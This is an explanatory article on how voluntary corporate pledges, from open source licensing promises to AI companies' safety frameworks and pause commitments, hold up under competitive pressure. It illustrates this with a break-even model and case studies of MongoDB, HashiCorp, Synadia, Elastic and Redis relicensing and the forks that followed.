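# How durable corporate openness and safety pledges are under competitive pressure

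## What a corporate pledge is and how competition puts it under strain

A corporate pledge is a public promise that a company makes about its future conduct without being legally required to. Software companies have promised to keep their code open to everyone, including competitors. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have promised to publish their research, to put the public ahead of shareholders, and to withhold systems they cannot make safe. Companies weaken or abandon many such promises after a market shock, meaning a change in competition, funding or demand that makes the promises much harder to keep. Anyone who relies on a pledge, whether as a customer, employee, donor, investor or legislator, has to judge beforehand how well it will hold up.

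A company can make a pledge without using the word "promise". Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced how AI companies' safety policies changed from version to version, and counted plain statements of practice as commitments. If a policy says the company tests every model before release, readers will reasonably expect the testing to continue.

### Openness pledges

In software, openness usually means releasing code under an open source licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code and has been approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard. The Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) lists ten criteria. The criterion that hurts companies under competition is the ban on discriminating against fields of endeavour, because it stops a company from opening its code to other users while excluding a cloud provider that sells the same program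 as a service.

A source-available licence does shut that provider out, because it lets anyone read the code but forbids some uses, usually competing services. Relicensing means issuing future versions of a program under different terms, in this case by moving from an open source licence to a source-available one. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that their vendors had relicensed in this way since 2018, when the database company MongoDB did so. Where outsiders wrote part of the code, the company often relies on a contributor agreement, a contract in which they give it rights over their work, frequently including the right to relicense. Users who object can start a fork, an independent continuation of the project from its last openly licensed version.

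The AI counterpart is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) others can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not count such models, including Meta's Llama 4, as fully open, because full openness also requires releasing the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. An AI company can also pledge that its researchers will publish their findings.

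### Safety pledges

AI companies make most of their safety pledges in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities require. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A company usually pledges to apply a certain safeguard if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Some frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready.

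Sixteen companies signed a short safety pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds. They also promise to give this work sufficient resources. Under the pledge, their approaches "may evolve", as long as they explain the changes publicly. Other safety pledges limit how models are used, for instance by barring customers from certain uses.

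A competitor clause in a pledge lets a company relax a safeguard if rivals do not apply an equivalent one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation group METR devise these frameworks in 2023 and later joined the AI company Anthropic, quotes METR's original advice in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). METR said a developer could keep scaling up its models if others' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other remedy, but that it should then tell its staff, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

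A company that abandons an openness pledge cannot take back the model weights it has already released because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, no one can recall every copy. Users of an abandoned open source project likewise keep the last open version. But people who relied on a promise to withhold a dangerous model are left with nothing when the company breaks it, and if the company has released the weights, it cannot reverse the release.

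Openness and safety pledges can also conflict. In a 2016 email included in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worried that open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. A company may therefore retreat from openness for safety reasons, commercial reasons, or both, and the retreat alone is not enough to tell which.

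### The timing problem

A company makes a pledge when goodwill, recruits or donors are most valuable to it, but has to keep that pledge later, when its rivals, investors or costs have changed.

Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, analyzed this problem for promises that no court enforces, such as lifetime employment. Workers who believe the promise accept low pay when young and learn how the particular firm works, which benefits shareholders. Years later, the same workers cost more than they produce, and firing them would raise the value of the firm. The firm then has a financial reason to break the promise, even if it made the promise sincerely.

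OpenAI left an unusually clear record of the same pattern. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and which would share any patents with the world. In an email the next year, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", but he expected less openness as the technology came closer. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, while its leaders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. OpenAI later explained that it had to change its nonprofit structure to raise that money. The email became public only when OpenAI released it in 2024, so a researcher weighing a job offer in 2016 could read the founding announcement but not the email.

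Software vendors follow a similar pattern. Foster describes investors growing impatient with a vendor whose revenue depends on an open source project, especially when large cloud providers sell the same code to the same customers. Foster also quotes Riehle, another researcher of open source business, who observes that vendors typically leave open source only once they need its goodwill less urgently because their product has matured and found its market.

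A pledge can come under strain because of what rivals do, even if nothing has changed inside the company that made it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow, because a laboratory that spends less on safety has lower costs.

### When breaking a pledge pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise without a court to compel it. Their answer was that the seller must earn enough above cost on future sales that losing those sales would hurt more than cheating would gain. With the chance of legal enforcement and the departure of users and staff added as separate terms, the condition for breaking a pledge becomes

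$$G > pF + X + R$$

Here G is the gain from breaking the pledge, including any costs saved, p is the chance that someone enforces it, and F is the penalty if they do. X is the loss from users and staff who leave. R is the loss of reputation among future customers, recruits and partners, who will trust the company less. Each amount covers the same period in today's money, and no one should be counted in both X and R.

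Suppose a company sells support for its own open source database. All figures here are invented, in millions of dollars over five years. Relicensing would bring in 20. There is a 5% chance that anyone could enforce the promise of openness, with a penalty of 40, so the expected penalty, pF, is 2. Departing users would cost 15 and lost reputation 10. Breaking the pledge would therefore cost 27 and gain 20, so the company keeps it. Then a cloud provider starts selling the same database as a service. Relicensing would now win back customers worth 45, which is more than the 27 it would cost, so the company breaks the pledge.

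| Invented case | G | pF | X | R | Cost of breaking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 20 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 27 | Kept |
| Cloud rival arrives | 45 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 27 | Broken |
| Rival arrives, but users can move to a well-funded fork | 45 | 2 | 35 | 10 | 47 | Kept |
| Rival arrives, but a contract raises the chance of enforcement to 60% | 45 | 24 | 15 | 10 | 49 | Kept |
| No rival, but a mature product needs little goodwill | 20 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 19 | Broken |

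In this example, either a credible fork or an enforceable contract is enough to preserve the pledge, but neither would be enough alone if the gain from breaking it were 50. If nobody has standing to sue, p is zero and the size of the penalty F makes no difference. The last row shows that the timing problem can arise even without a rival.

Shocks can also reduce the right-hand side of the inequality. If competition cuts a company's margins, it has less future profit to lose, and by Klein and Leffler's reasoning its reputation restrains it less. If every rival has already dropped the same safeguard, staff who care about it have nowhere better to go, so X shrinks.

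The inequality assumes that executives decide by calculation whether to keep a promise, which Shleifer and Summers thought implausible as a full account of trust. They note that after the inflation of the late 1970s, most American pension plans that promised a fixed benefit raised their payments although no contract obliged them to. In their view, shareholders deliberately pick managers who will honour promises even at shareholders' expense, because such managers make the promises believable. This protection lasts only as long as those managers stay. A hostile bidder can buy the company, replace them and profit from breaking their promises. A founder's personal honesty is therefore evidence that a pledge will be kept, but how strong that evidence is depends on who can remove the founder.

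### Five outcomes

Past pledges are useful evidence only when sorted by outcome. A company may have kept its pledge even though doing so hurt its business, never faced pressure to break it, openly withdrawn it, reinterpreted it, or broken it without saying so.

A company keeps a pledge at a cost when it gives up a substantial gain that it could have had by breaking the pledge. Only this outcome directly shows that a pledge is strong, and only against temptations up to that size. In the invented example, the database company kept its pledge when G was 20, so its breaking point is 20 or above, but we can't predict from this what it will do when G is 45.

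An untested pledge is no evidence of durability. Until the pressure to break a pledge is strong enough, a company that would give way easily looks the same as one that would hold out much longer. Some pledges go untested because they describe what the company would have done anyway, and others because their conditions are never met. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 limited them to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. Read literally, those terms required nothing of a signatory that trailed the frontier. A long record of keeping such a pledge is therefore weak evidence that it would survive competition.

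In an open withdrawal, the company announces the change and gives its reasons. Anthropic (2026) did this when it gave up its pause commitment before reaching the capability levels at which the safeguards looked hardest to achieve alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered this a broken commitment, while Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied that the company had always kept the right to revise. Karnofsky also argues more broadly that rigid promises about a fast-changing field can bind a company to measures that do little for safety. That may well be right, but someone who has relied on a pledge still needs to know whether it will last, whatever they think about whether it should.

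A company can reinterpret a pledge without changing its wording. The standard example is the "Open" in OpenAI's name. The founding announcement paired the name with publication and shared patents. In 2024, however, OpenAI endorsed Sutskever's reading, in which everyone should benefit from AI but the company need not share the science. Loose wording makes reinterpretation easy because no one can point to a sentence that the company has deleted.

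In a silent breach, a company stops doing what it promised without announcing it. Outsiders often cannot tell this apart from a kept pledge. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero there means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it does not discuss would get the same score as one that had done nothing.

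Changes to the text of a pledge are easier to measure than changes in conduct. Zhu examined eight revisions of safety frameworks for which the company had published some account of the changes. For 64% of the material changes, that account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if an account gets credit for naming the general class of commitment. Across twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. These percentages are approximate, because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently. Zhu also warns against inferring intent from an omission. A company may go on behaving as before after a quiet edit, so the edit is not yet a breach, but it removes the wording anyone would need to prove one later.

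### The questions to ask

An assessor can turn all this into eight questions. The first is who can change the pledge, because if the company cannot change it alone, the size of the temptation to do so matters much less.

1. Who can change it? Look for a licence, charter or contract that needs someone else's consent, and for contributor agreements that remove that need.
2. Who can leave? Users with a workable fork and staff with other offers raise X. Customers whose data or systems tie them to the company do not.
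3. Does it still pay? Compare what the pledge brings the company today with what it brought when the company made it.
4. Who can enforce it? There has to be a particular person or office with the standing, the money and the will to act.
5. Who controls the board? Investors may be able to replace the people who made the promise. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, gives directors more room to resist, but shareholders may still choose the directors.
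6. What are its conditions? Read the thresholds, the right to revise, and any competitor clause.
7. Is a breach visible? Ask what an outsider would see, and how soon, if the company stopped complying tomorrow.
8. Is there a law behind it? A pledge that was voluntary when made can acquire legal force afterwards, as some safety frameworks have begun to do, and p then rises without any change of heart in the company.

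## Whether the company can change the promise on its own

An open source licence is a permission that a program's copyright owners give to everyone else. The owners do not need this permission, so its conditions do not bind them, and they can offer the next version on other terms. They usually cannot withdraw the permission for a version they have already released. The GNU General Public License (GPL), for example, makes users' rights irrevocable as long as users meet its conditions.

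However, a company that relicenses can release later fixes only under the new terms, so the last open version gradually goes out of date. MongoDB (2018) applied the new terms even to future fixes for old versions when it relicensed its database. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing computer infrastructure, told competitors that they could not use its future bug fixes and security patches.

### Who holds the rights

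A company that wrote every line of a program can relicense it without asking anyone, just as an AI company that trained its own open-weight model can keep the next one closed. But many open source companies accept code from outsiders, who own the copyright in what they write. The company then needs their permission to put that code under new terms.

A contributor agreement gives that permission in advance. Under HashiCorp's *Contributor License Agreement*, contributors keep their copyright but grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to change, distribute and "sublicense" their work. The right to sublicense lets HashiCorp pass the code on under terms it chooses. Some agreements go further. Contributors to MariaDB, another database company, make it a joint owner of their code, and contributors to Realm, a MongoDB subsidiary, sign over ownership entirely.

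It also matters who receives the rights. *No more CLA* (2018) found identical copyright and patent grants in the agreements of companies such as HashiCorp and in that of Jenkins, a project whose contributors grant their rights to a charity. It approved of the grant to the charity but called giving a company the same rights over volunteer work "absolutely nuts". *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023) explains that an American charity's charter would probably prevent it from moving its code to a licence that is not open, whereas a company would face no legal obstacle.

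With a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, the company does not even need a contributor agreement, because anyone, including the original company, can build a restricted product from the code if they keep the required notices. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell sums up these licences as "Do what you want with this software" in *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause* (2019). The search company Elastic used the Apache licence until it adopted restrictive terms in 2021. The Open Source Initiative's board complained in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* that outsiders had given their work to the public and now found it inside a proprietary product.

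Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, are stricter. Anyone who distributes a changed version must use the same licence, including a company that uses outsiders' code. However, the GPL allows a company to get separate permission from contributors, which it can do through a contributor agreement. A company that uses both the GPL and such an agreement can sell the whole program on any terms, while everyone else must share the changes they distribute. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft, objects that some vendors have exploited this position by using minor licence violations to press users into buying a proprietary licence.

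If the licence is copyleft and outsiders have signed no such agreement, the company cannot relicense their code on its own. For example, copyright in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is spread across tens of thousands of individuals and companies, and none of them has given any organisation the right to relicense. Edge therefore considers a change of licence effectively impossible, though he adds that this could one day become a problem. Mitchell (2023), in *Real and Imagined CLA Overreach*, describes Linux as "locked open" and argues that disputes over contributor agreements are really about whether projects should lock themselves in like this.

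### MongoDB and the Server Side Public License

MongoDB was free to relicense its database because it had required outside programmers to sign a contributor agreement. Until October 2018, the database was under the Affero GPL (AGPL), a copyleft licence written for online services. The ordinary GPL requires people to share their changes only when they distribute a program, so a company that just runs a modified version on its own servers can keep its changes private. Under the AGPL, anyone who modifies the program and lets others use it over a network must publish the modified version.

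Eliot Horowitz (2018), MongoDB's co-founder and chief technology officer, complained in *MongoDB Server Side Public License, Version 1* that cloud providers charged significant fees for access to the database but might not contribute enough in return. The AGPL gave MongoDB little leverage over them because a provider that ran the program unmodified owed nothing, and it was unclear whether the licence covered the provider's own hosting and management software. These providers also competed directly with Atlas, MongoDB's hosted service. MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* explains that the company chose to write a new licence rather than fight over the AGPL's limits in court.

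The result was the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which MongoDB adapted from the GPL and introduced on 16 October 2018. The main change is section 13, which applies to anyone who offers the program's functionality to third parties as a service. They must publish, free of charge and under the SSPL, the source code of everything they use to run the service, including management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software. The published code must be complete enough for a user to run the same service. According to Horowitz (2019), in *Approval*, a company that only uses MongoDB as the database behind its own online product does not have to publish any code.

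Section 13 of the SSPL allows competing services, but a large cloud provider would have to release the source code of its hosting system to offer one. MongoDB can run Atlas without doing so because it holds the rights to the database and does not need the SSPL's permission. The licence could not stop rivals from imitating the database, and Amazon released a compatible service called DocumentDB, according to Wikipedia's *Server Side Public License*.

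MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the SSPL on the same day it issued the licence. Participants in the public review objected that nobody could comply with it, because some of the software behind any modern service is proprietary or carries an incompatible licence. They also doubted that section 13 met the Open Source Definition, which bars licences from restricting other software. *SSPL is a free license* (rqosa, 2025), a reader's comment on the news site LWN, points out that Bruce Perens, the definition's main author, argued that the section also discriminated against a field of endeavour. MongoDB offered a softer version in November and a narrower definition of a competing service in February. In March 2019 Horowitz withdrew the application, conceding that it lacked the necessary consensus.

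Mitchell considered this a wasted opportunity because, in his view, the SSPL was fundamentally different from the Commons Clause, an add-on that restricts the commercial use of open source code. But the review could not protect anyone who was relying on MongoDB's openness, because the Initiative could refuse to call the SSPL open source but could not stop MongoDB from using it. MongoDB's *Software and Documentation* names version 1.0 as the company's licence, and that version lacks the concessions MongoDB offered during the review.

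### HashiCorp and the Business Source License

HashiCorp had explicitly promised not to do what MongoDB did. In HashiCorp's *Introducing a CLA to Open Source Contributions*, an undated post from 2018 or earlier, one of the founders wrote that the company was "not interested in exotic licensing schemes" and would keep its open source software under the same licence, for most projects the copyleft Mozilla Public License (MPL). The same post introduced the contributor agreement that later allowed the company to break this promise.

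Edge compared the agreement before and after the change and found that only the text around the legal terms was different. The introduction had described the agreement as a way to ensure that projects stayed under "Free and Open Source licenses", and HashiCorp changed this to "source code-available licenses". The promise of openness had appeared only in the introduction, and the contributors' grant of rights did not limit HashiCorp to open source licenses.

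On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp (2023) moved future releases of its products from the MPL to the Business Source License (BSL). The change covered Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud infrastructure. The standard BSL text lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, but allows production use only as far as the company grants it. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) permits all production use except offering the program to third parties, hosted or embedded in another product, in competition with HashiCorp's paid versions. Organisations can still use the tools internally.

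Each version converts to the MPL four years after publication, so the first BSL releases will not become open source before August 2027. A rival that waits for them will get four-year-old software. Still, the conversion is a firmer promise than the one in the founder's post because it is a term of each version's licence. HashiCorp can leave the term out of later versions, but users of existing ones already have it.

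HashiCorp said it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year developing its open source products, while other vendors sold that work "without providing material contributions back". It presented the BSL as an alternative to closing the source entirely, which many vendors had done. The company was also under financial pressure. ITPro's *HashiCorp prioritizes its business with BSL license switch* reports that its share price had fallen substantially that June after its quarterly results.

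The critics organised as OpenTF, which went on to fork Terraform as OpenTofu. OpenTF argued that most of its members who had contributed code would never have signed the agreement if the project had been under the BSL, and it called the change "a bait and switch". It accepted that HashiCorp deserved a return on its investment, but thought a tool's creators already had a commercial advantage from being at the centre of its ecosystem. In its manifesto, which Edge quotes, the group also complained that the BSL terms were too vague for businesses to know whether they counted as competitors, or might become competitors when HashiCorp's products changed.

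HashiCorp dealt with part of that complaint two months later. The earlier wording, preserved in a consultant's web note called *Business Source License*, ruled out any hosted or embedded offering "competitive with HashiCorp's products". The October 2023 text narrows this to competition with paid versions and exempts free products. It also guarantees that a product that does not compete at launch will not fall under the ban later just because HashiCorp adds features. These changes favoured users, but HashiCorp could make them without anyone else's agreement. It can also change its licensing FAQ on its own. HashiCorp (2023) describes this guidance as binding "now and in the future", yet the page's change log lists five updates in the first eight months. HashiCorp describes them as additions and minor corrections, but users still depend on the company's reading of its own terms.

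OpenTF asked HashiCorp to restore the open licence and commit to it forever. Edge doubted that such a commitment would be worth much, since a new owner could drop it, and thought the shareholders might well resist making it.

### Synadia and NATS

NATS is a messaging system that connects programs running on different machines. Its creator, Derek Collison, runs the company Synadia, which donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in 2018. The CNCF is a branch of the nonprofit Linux Foundation that hosts software shared by competing companies. Because NATS used the permissive Apache licence, Synadia could have built a restricted version under a new name at any time, but it wanted to keep the NATS name.

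Synadia's lawyers wrote to CNCF in March 2025 demanding full control of the nats.io web domain and the project's code repositories within two weeks, according to Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*. CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025) quotes the letter and Synadia's proposal for leaving the foundation. Synadia intended to take "complete and exclusive governance" of NATS, remain sole owner of the trademark and put the server software under the BSL.

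*Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io* (Collison, 2025) replied that Synadia had never considered relicensing all of the code and that an Apache-licensed server would always be available. Collison said Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97% of the contributions to the server, while some organisations that relied heavily on NATS had stopped paying because it worked so well. CNCF emphasised that more than 700 other organisations had contributed to the project. Both figures can be right, since many of those organisations may each have contributed very little.

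CNCF controlled the domain and the repositories, but Synadia still held the trademark registrations. CNCF's charter requires every project to transfer its trademarks to the Linux Foundation, and by CNCF's account Synadia had promised in writing to do so. A dispute with Major League Baseball over the name NATS, also short for the Washington Nationals, delayed the transfer. CNCF helped pay for lawyers and reimbursed Synadia $10,000 after the dispute ended, but Synadia never completed the transfer.

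Collison confirmed to Runtime that Synadia had accepted the money. He said the company had believed at the time that it had to transfer the trademark only once NATS "graduated", or reached CNCF's highest level of maturity. The Stack's *We want it back* reports that Synadia's lawyers argued the commitment was "not an actual assignment of any rights" and was too vague to enforce.

CNCF refused the demands, made the dispute public on 24 April and asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations. A week later the two sides settled. In their joint announcement, CNCF (2025) reported that Synadia would assign both registrations to the Linux Foundation and CNCF would keep the domain and the repositories. NATS would stay under the Apache licence, and Synadia would have to use a new name for any proprietary fork. On 13 May, Collison (2025) wrote in *Synadia and the NATS project* that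 Synadia "had been considering" the BSL version.

No court ruled on whether CNCF could have enforced its charter. Collison told Runtime that he gave way because the fight was not worth the damage to the ecosystem, so public pressure may have mattered more than the contract. Synadia could not simply take the domain or the repositories, which CNCF already controlled, but it could use the trademark as leverage because CNCF had not completed the transfer after about five years. CNCF's chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, said the foundation had assumed that its members would follow the rules.

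### What to read

An assessor should start with the licence on the current version. If it is permissive, the company can restrict its next version whatever the contributor agreement says. If it is copyleft, this depends on the grant of rights in the contributor agreement, not the introduction. A right to sublicense, joint ownership or a full transfer of copyright usually means that the company can act alone. If there is no agreement, the answer depends on how much of the code outsiders wrote. A company could realistically rewrite 3% of a program, but not most of the Linux kernel.

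The next step is to check the public register for the trademark's owner and find out who controls the web domain and the repositories. A promise to transfer any of these is not enough.

It also matters who can amend the rules. A company can rewrite its own blog posts and guidance whenever it likes. A foundation's charter gives the decision to others, but they can change too. Kubernetes, another CNCF project, has its own contributor agreements, and Edge notes that the Linux Foundation is a trade association, not a charity. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that its members' interests will shift enough for them to want a different licence.

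## Whether users and contributors can leave

A company that can relicense its software on its own may still decide not to if it expects users and contributors to leave. In open source, they leave by forking the last open version. If the fork is good, the company can lose customers, free outside labour and its place as the only source of the software. The search company Elastic and the database company Redis both promised to keep their core programs under a permissive licence. Both broke the promise, had their software forked, and later offered an open source licence again on stricter terms.

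### Elastic and OpenSearch

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data, and Kibana, which displays the results. In February 2018 it announced that it would publish the code of X-Pack, its proprietary add-ons, under a source-available licence. Its founder, Shay Banon, wrote in *Doubling Down on Open* (2018) that the existing Apache-licensed code would keep its licence, and added, "We will remain an open source company."

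Elastic went further on a separate page about X-Pack. According to *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, Elastic wrote there that it had not changed the licence of any Apache code in its four main products, "and we never will". AWS was not a neutral source, but WP Tavern's *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing* reports the same promise. AWS says Elastic later added a footnote to the page saying "circumstances have changed".

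In January 2021, Elastic announced that from version 7.11, users of Elasticsearch and Kibana would have to choose between the SSPL and Elastic's own licence. Banon explained in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that some cloud providers sold the products as a service without contributing back, which diverted money from development. He expected most users to notice no change, because over 90% of new downloads were already under Elastic's licence.

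In a follow-up post, Elastic's *Amazon*, Banon blamed Amazon in particular. Amazon had named its product Amazon Elasticsearch Service without permission, and its chief technology officer had wrongly tweeted that Elastic was a partner in it. Elastic had already sued over the trademark. AWS replied, "We didn't make them do anything", and argued that Elastic wanted to lock out rivals to build a bigger business. Hall (2021), in *Is Elastic Stretching the Truth in Its Spat With AWS*, also suspected that Amazon's conduct mattered less than Elastic claimed.

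AWS announced its fork within about a week and launched it as OpenSearch that April. AWS was unusually well prepared because it had been publishing its own distribution of Elasticsearch since 2019 and had sent fixes to Elastic. It also says it never sells a service based on an open source project unless it could maintain the code itself.

Later that year Elastic made switching slightly harder. It announced that future versions of its client libraries, which other programs use to connect to Elasticsearch, would "fail early" if the server lacked the expected capabilities. Elastic said this would spare users unpredictable errors, but it also meant that a customer moving to a fork might have to replace the libraries too.

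In August 2024 Elastic added a third licence option, the AGPL, the copyleft licence for online services that MongoDB had abandoned in 2018. Banon denied that the 2021 change had been a mistake. He wrote that Elastic had made it "knowing it would result in a fork", that Amazon was now fully invested in that fork, and that the market confusion was mostly over. Elastic could therefore safely return to open source, and an approved licence would remove any doubt that it had.

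Elastic's return to open source was only partial. It did not restore the Apache licence, and its *FAQ on 2021 License Change* explains that the AGPL option covers the source code, while the company's ready-built releases stay under Elastic's own licence.

### Redis and Valkey

Redis is a database that keeps data in memory for speed. Its core was under the BSD licence, which is as permissive as Apache. In August 2018 the company behind it, then called Redis Labs, moved some add-on modules to a more restrictive licence, and many people thought the change applied to Redis itself. Redis (2018) answered that the core's licence "is BSD and will always remain BSD". Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, gave the same assurance. LWN warned at the time that the promise "may not be ironclad", because at least some contributors had signed an agreement that might allow relicensing.

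The promise lasted five and a half years, until 20 March 2024, when Redis (2024) put all future versions under a choice of two source-available licences, the SSPL and one of its own. Redis said that most of its commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, which it accused of turning its investment into a commodity. It also wanted to merge its restricted modules into the core and stop maintaining several editions. Cloud providers would now need a paid agreement to host new versions, and Microsoft announced that it would continue to work with Redis. Redis promised critical security fixes for the old BSD versions until it released version 9.0, so users did not have to decide at once.

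Valkey, a fork hosted by the Linux Foundation, appeared eight days later. Redis then reversed course faster than Elastic had, adding the AGPL on 1 May 2025. Its chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the previous year's move had "achieved our goal", because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had damaged relations with the Redis community.

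Sanfilippo, who rejoined Redis in November 2024, wrote that the community had never accepted the SSPL as an open licence. He also wanted his own new code to be open source. But the AGPL did not restore Redis's original promise, since it is much stricter than BSD. Techzine points out that the company also kept a contributor agreement that lets it change the licence again.

### Who left, and who was never there

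To study how relicensing affects a project's workforce, Foster compared three programs with their forks: Elasticsearch with OpenSearch, Terraform with OpenTofu, and Redis with Valkey. Foster collected commits (recorded changes to the code) from periods before and after each relicensing, then worked out each contributor's employer from GitHub profiles, work email addresses and manual searches. The main counts include only people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects.

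The table combines these results with data on Valkey's first full year from Foster (2026), *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*. "Before" covers one year, and "After" covers one year for Elasticsearch and Terraform but six months for Redis.

| Program | Outside contributors before | Outside contributors after | Outsiders' share of commits before | Fork's contributors in its first year |
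|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 | 2 | 1% | OpenSearch: 7 from Amazon, 2 others |
| Terraform | 2 | 2 | 1% | OpenTofu: 31 people at 11 organisations |
| Redis | 12 | 0 | 54% | Valkey: 52 people at 13 companies |

Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no outside labour because outsiders had contributed almost nothing before the licence changes. The two outside contributors to HashiCorp's Terraform had added 84 lines of code in total in the year before its change. At Redis, by contrast, 12 outsiders had made 319 commits, almost twice as many as the company's own staff. Redis employees added more lines of code, which Foster attributes to a few very large changes.

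Within six months, no outsider was making five or more commits to Redis. A few made one to three shortly after the announcement, probably to finish work in progress. Five commits are harder to reach in a shorter period, but that cannot explain the drop, because the 12 had averaged about 13 commits each per half-year. Foster's figures also imply that Redis employees nearly doubled their rate of commits, but the project's total fell by about 30%.

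Lumbard, Afzali and Link's findings in *Before and After the Switch* (2026) seem at first to contradict this. They compared the year before relicensing with the year after in four projects: Kibana, MongoDB, Terraform and Schema Registry, a tool for managing data formats. They classified contributors as core, regular or occasional, and separated the vendor's staff from outsiders. Overall activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, and they found no evidence that core contributors from outside the vendor left in large numbers. Some core contributors became less active, while some inactive people became active.

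The two studies' results differ mainly because of which projects they chose. In all four projects in one study, the vendor's staff made most of the commits before and after the change, so none resembled Redis. The results agree on Terraform, which is in both studies.

The two studies also use different measures. Foster no longer counts a contributor who drops from twelve commits to three, whereas Lumbard and colleagues can record the drop as a move to a lower level. Neither study can count the people who would have joined if the project had stayed open. Lumbard and colleagues suggest that the damage may be in these missing newcomers, since relicensing may stall a community's growth.

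The share of commits from outsiders is therefore worth checking first when assessing a pledge. It is public and shows how much labour the company would risk losing by relicensing. It does not show whether users could leave, as OpenTofu demonstrates.

### A fork without the original programmers

Over 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed OpenTF's manifesto asking HashiCorp to restore Terraform's open licence. When HashiCorp refused, the group launched a fork, OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation, less than a month after the licence change. None of the 31 people who made at least five commits in the fork's first year had contributed to Terraform before. Foster describes them as starting from scratch with the code.

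Employees of Spacelift wrote more than half of the added lines, and employees of Env0 and Scalr wrote about another quarter. All three companies sell services for managing infrastructure with tools like Terraform, so HashiCorp's ban on competing products threatened their business and gave them a strong reason to pay programmers to learn the code.

Successful forks such as LibreOffice and MariaDB were usually backed by people from the original project. OpenSearch and OpenTofu suggest that money can make up for the lack of such people, at least for a few years. OpenSearch's contributor base broadened slowly. In its last year under Amazon's ownership, Amazon employees with ten or more commits still wrote 63% of the added lines, down from 80% in the first year.

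### What makes a fork credible

Valkey, a fork of Redis, had both developers and funding. According to Techzine, two of the five maintainers who decided what went into Redis worked at other companies, Madelyn Olson at Amazon and Zhao Zhao at Alibaba. Six engineers from Alibaba, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Tencent founded the fork. Valkey's *Documentation* says that companies selling hosted versions of Redis had long contributed to it, so many of them found it easy to decide to continue under the BSD license.

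Olson told the Linux Foundation that the contributors could "pick up where we left off". Of the 29 people who made at least five commits to Valkey in its first six months, 18 had worked on Redis. Valkey's founders only needed a new name, since Redis owned the old one, and a neutral host, which the Linux Foundation became. Users also had other options. Brockmeier (2024), in *The race to replace Redis*, counted at least four free alternatives a week after the change, including an older fork called KeyDB.

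MongoDB, which started the wave of relicensing in 2018, never faced a fork of this kind, probably in large part because of its old licence, the AGPL. RedMonk's *OSS*, an analysis by a firm that studies software developers, explains that big internet companies had forbidden their staff to use AGPL code because they feared its sharing requirements. The cloud providers that might have funded a MongoDB fork therefore had no service built on its code to protect.

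Amazon wrote DocumentDB, its MongoDB-compatible service, without using MongoDB's code and released it in January 2019, less than three months after MongoDB adopted the Server Side Public License (SSPL). RedMonk considers that far too little time to build such a service, so Amazon must have chosen to avoid the code while it was still open source.

MongoDB's case complicates the advice to prefer copyleft licences. Its contributor agreement let the company relicense despite the AGPL, while the AGPL discouraged the companies most able to maintain a fork. A permissive licence restrains the owner less, but it gives the owner's largest competitors a business reason to maintain the last open version.

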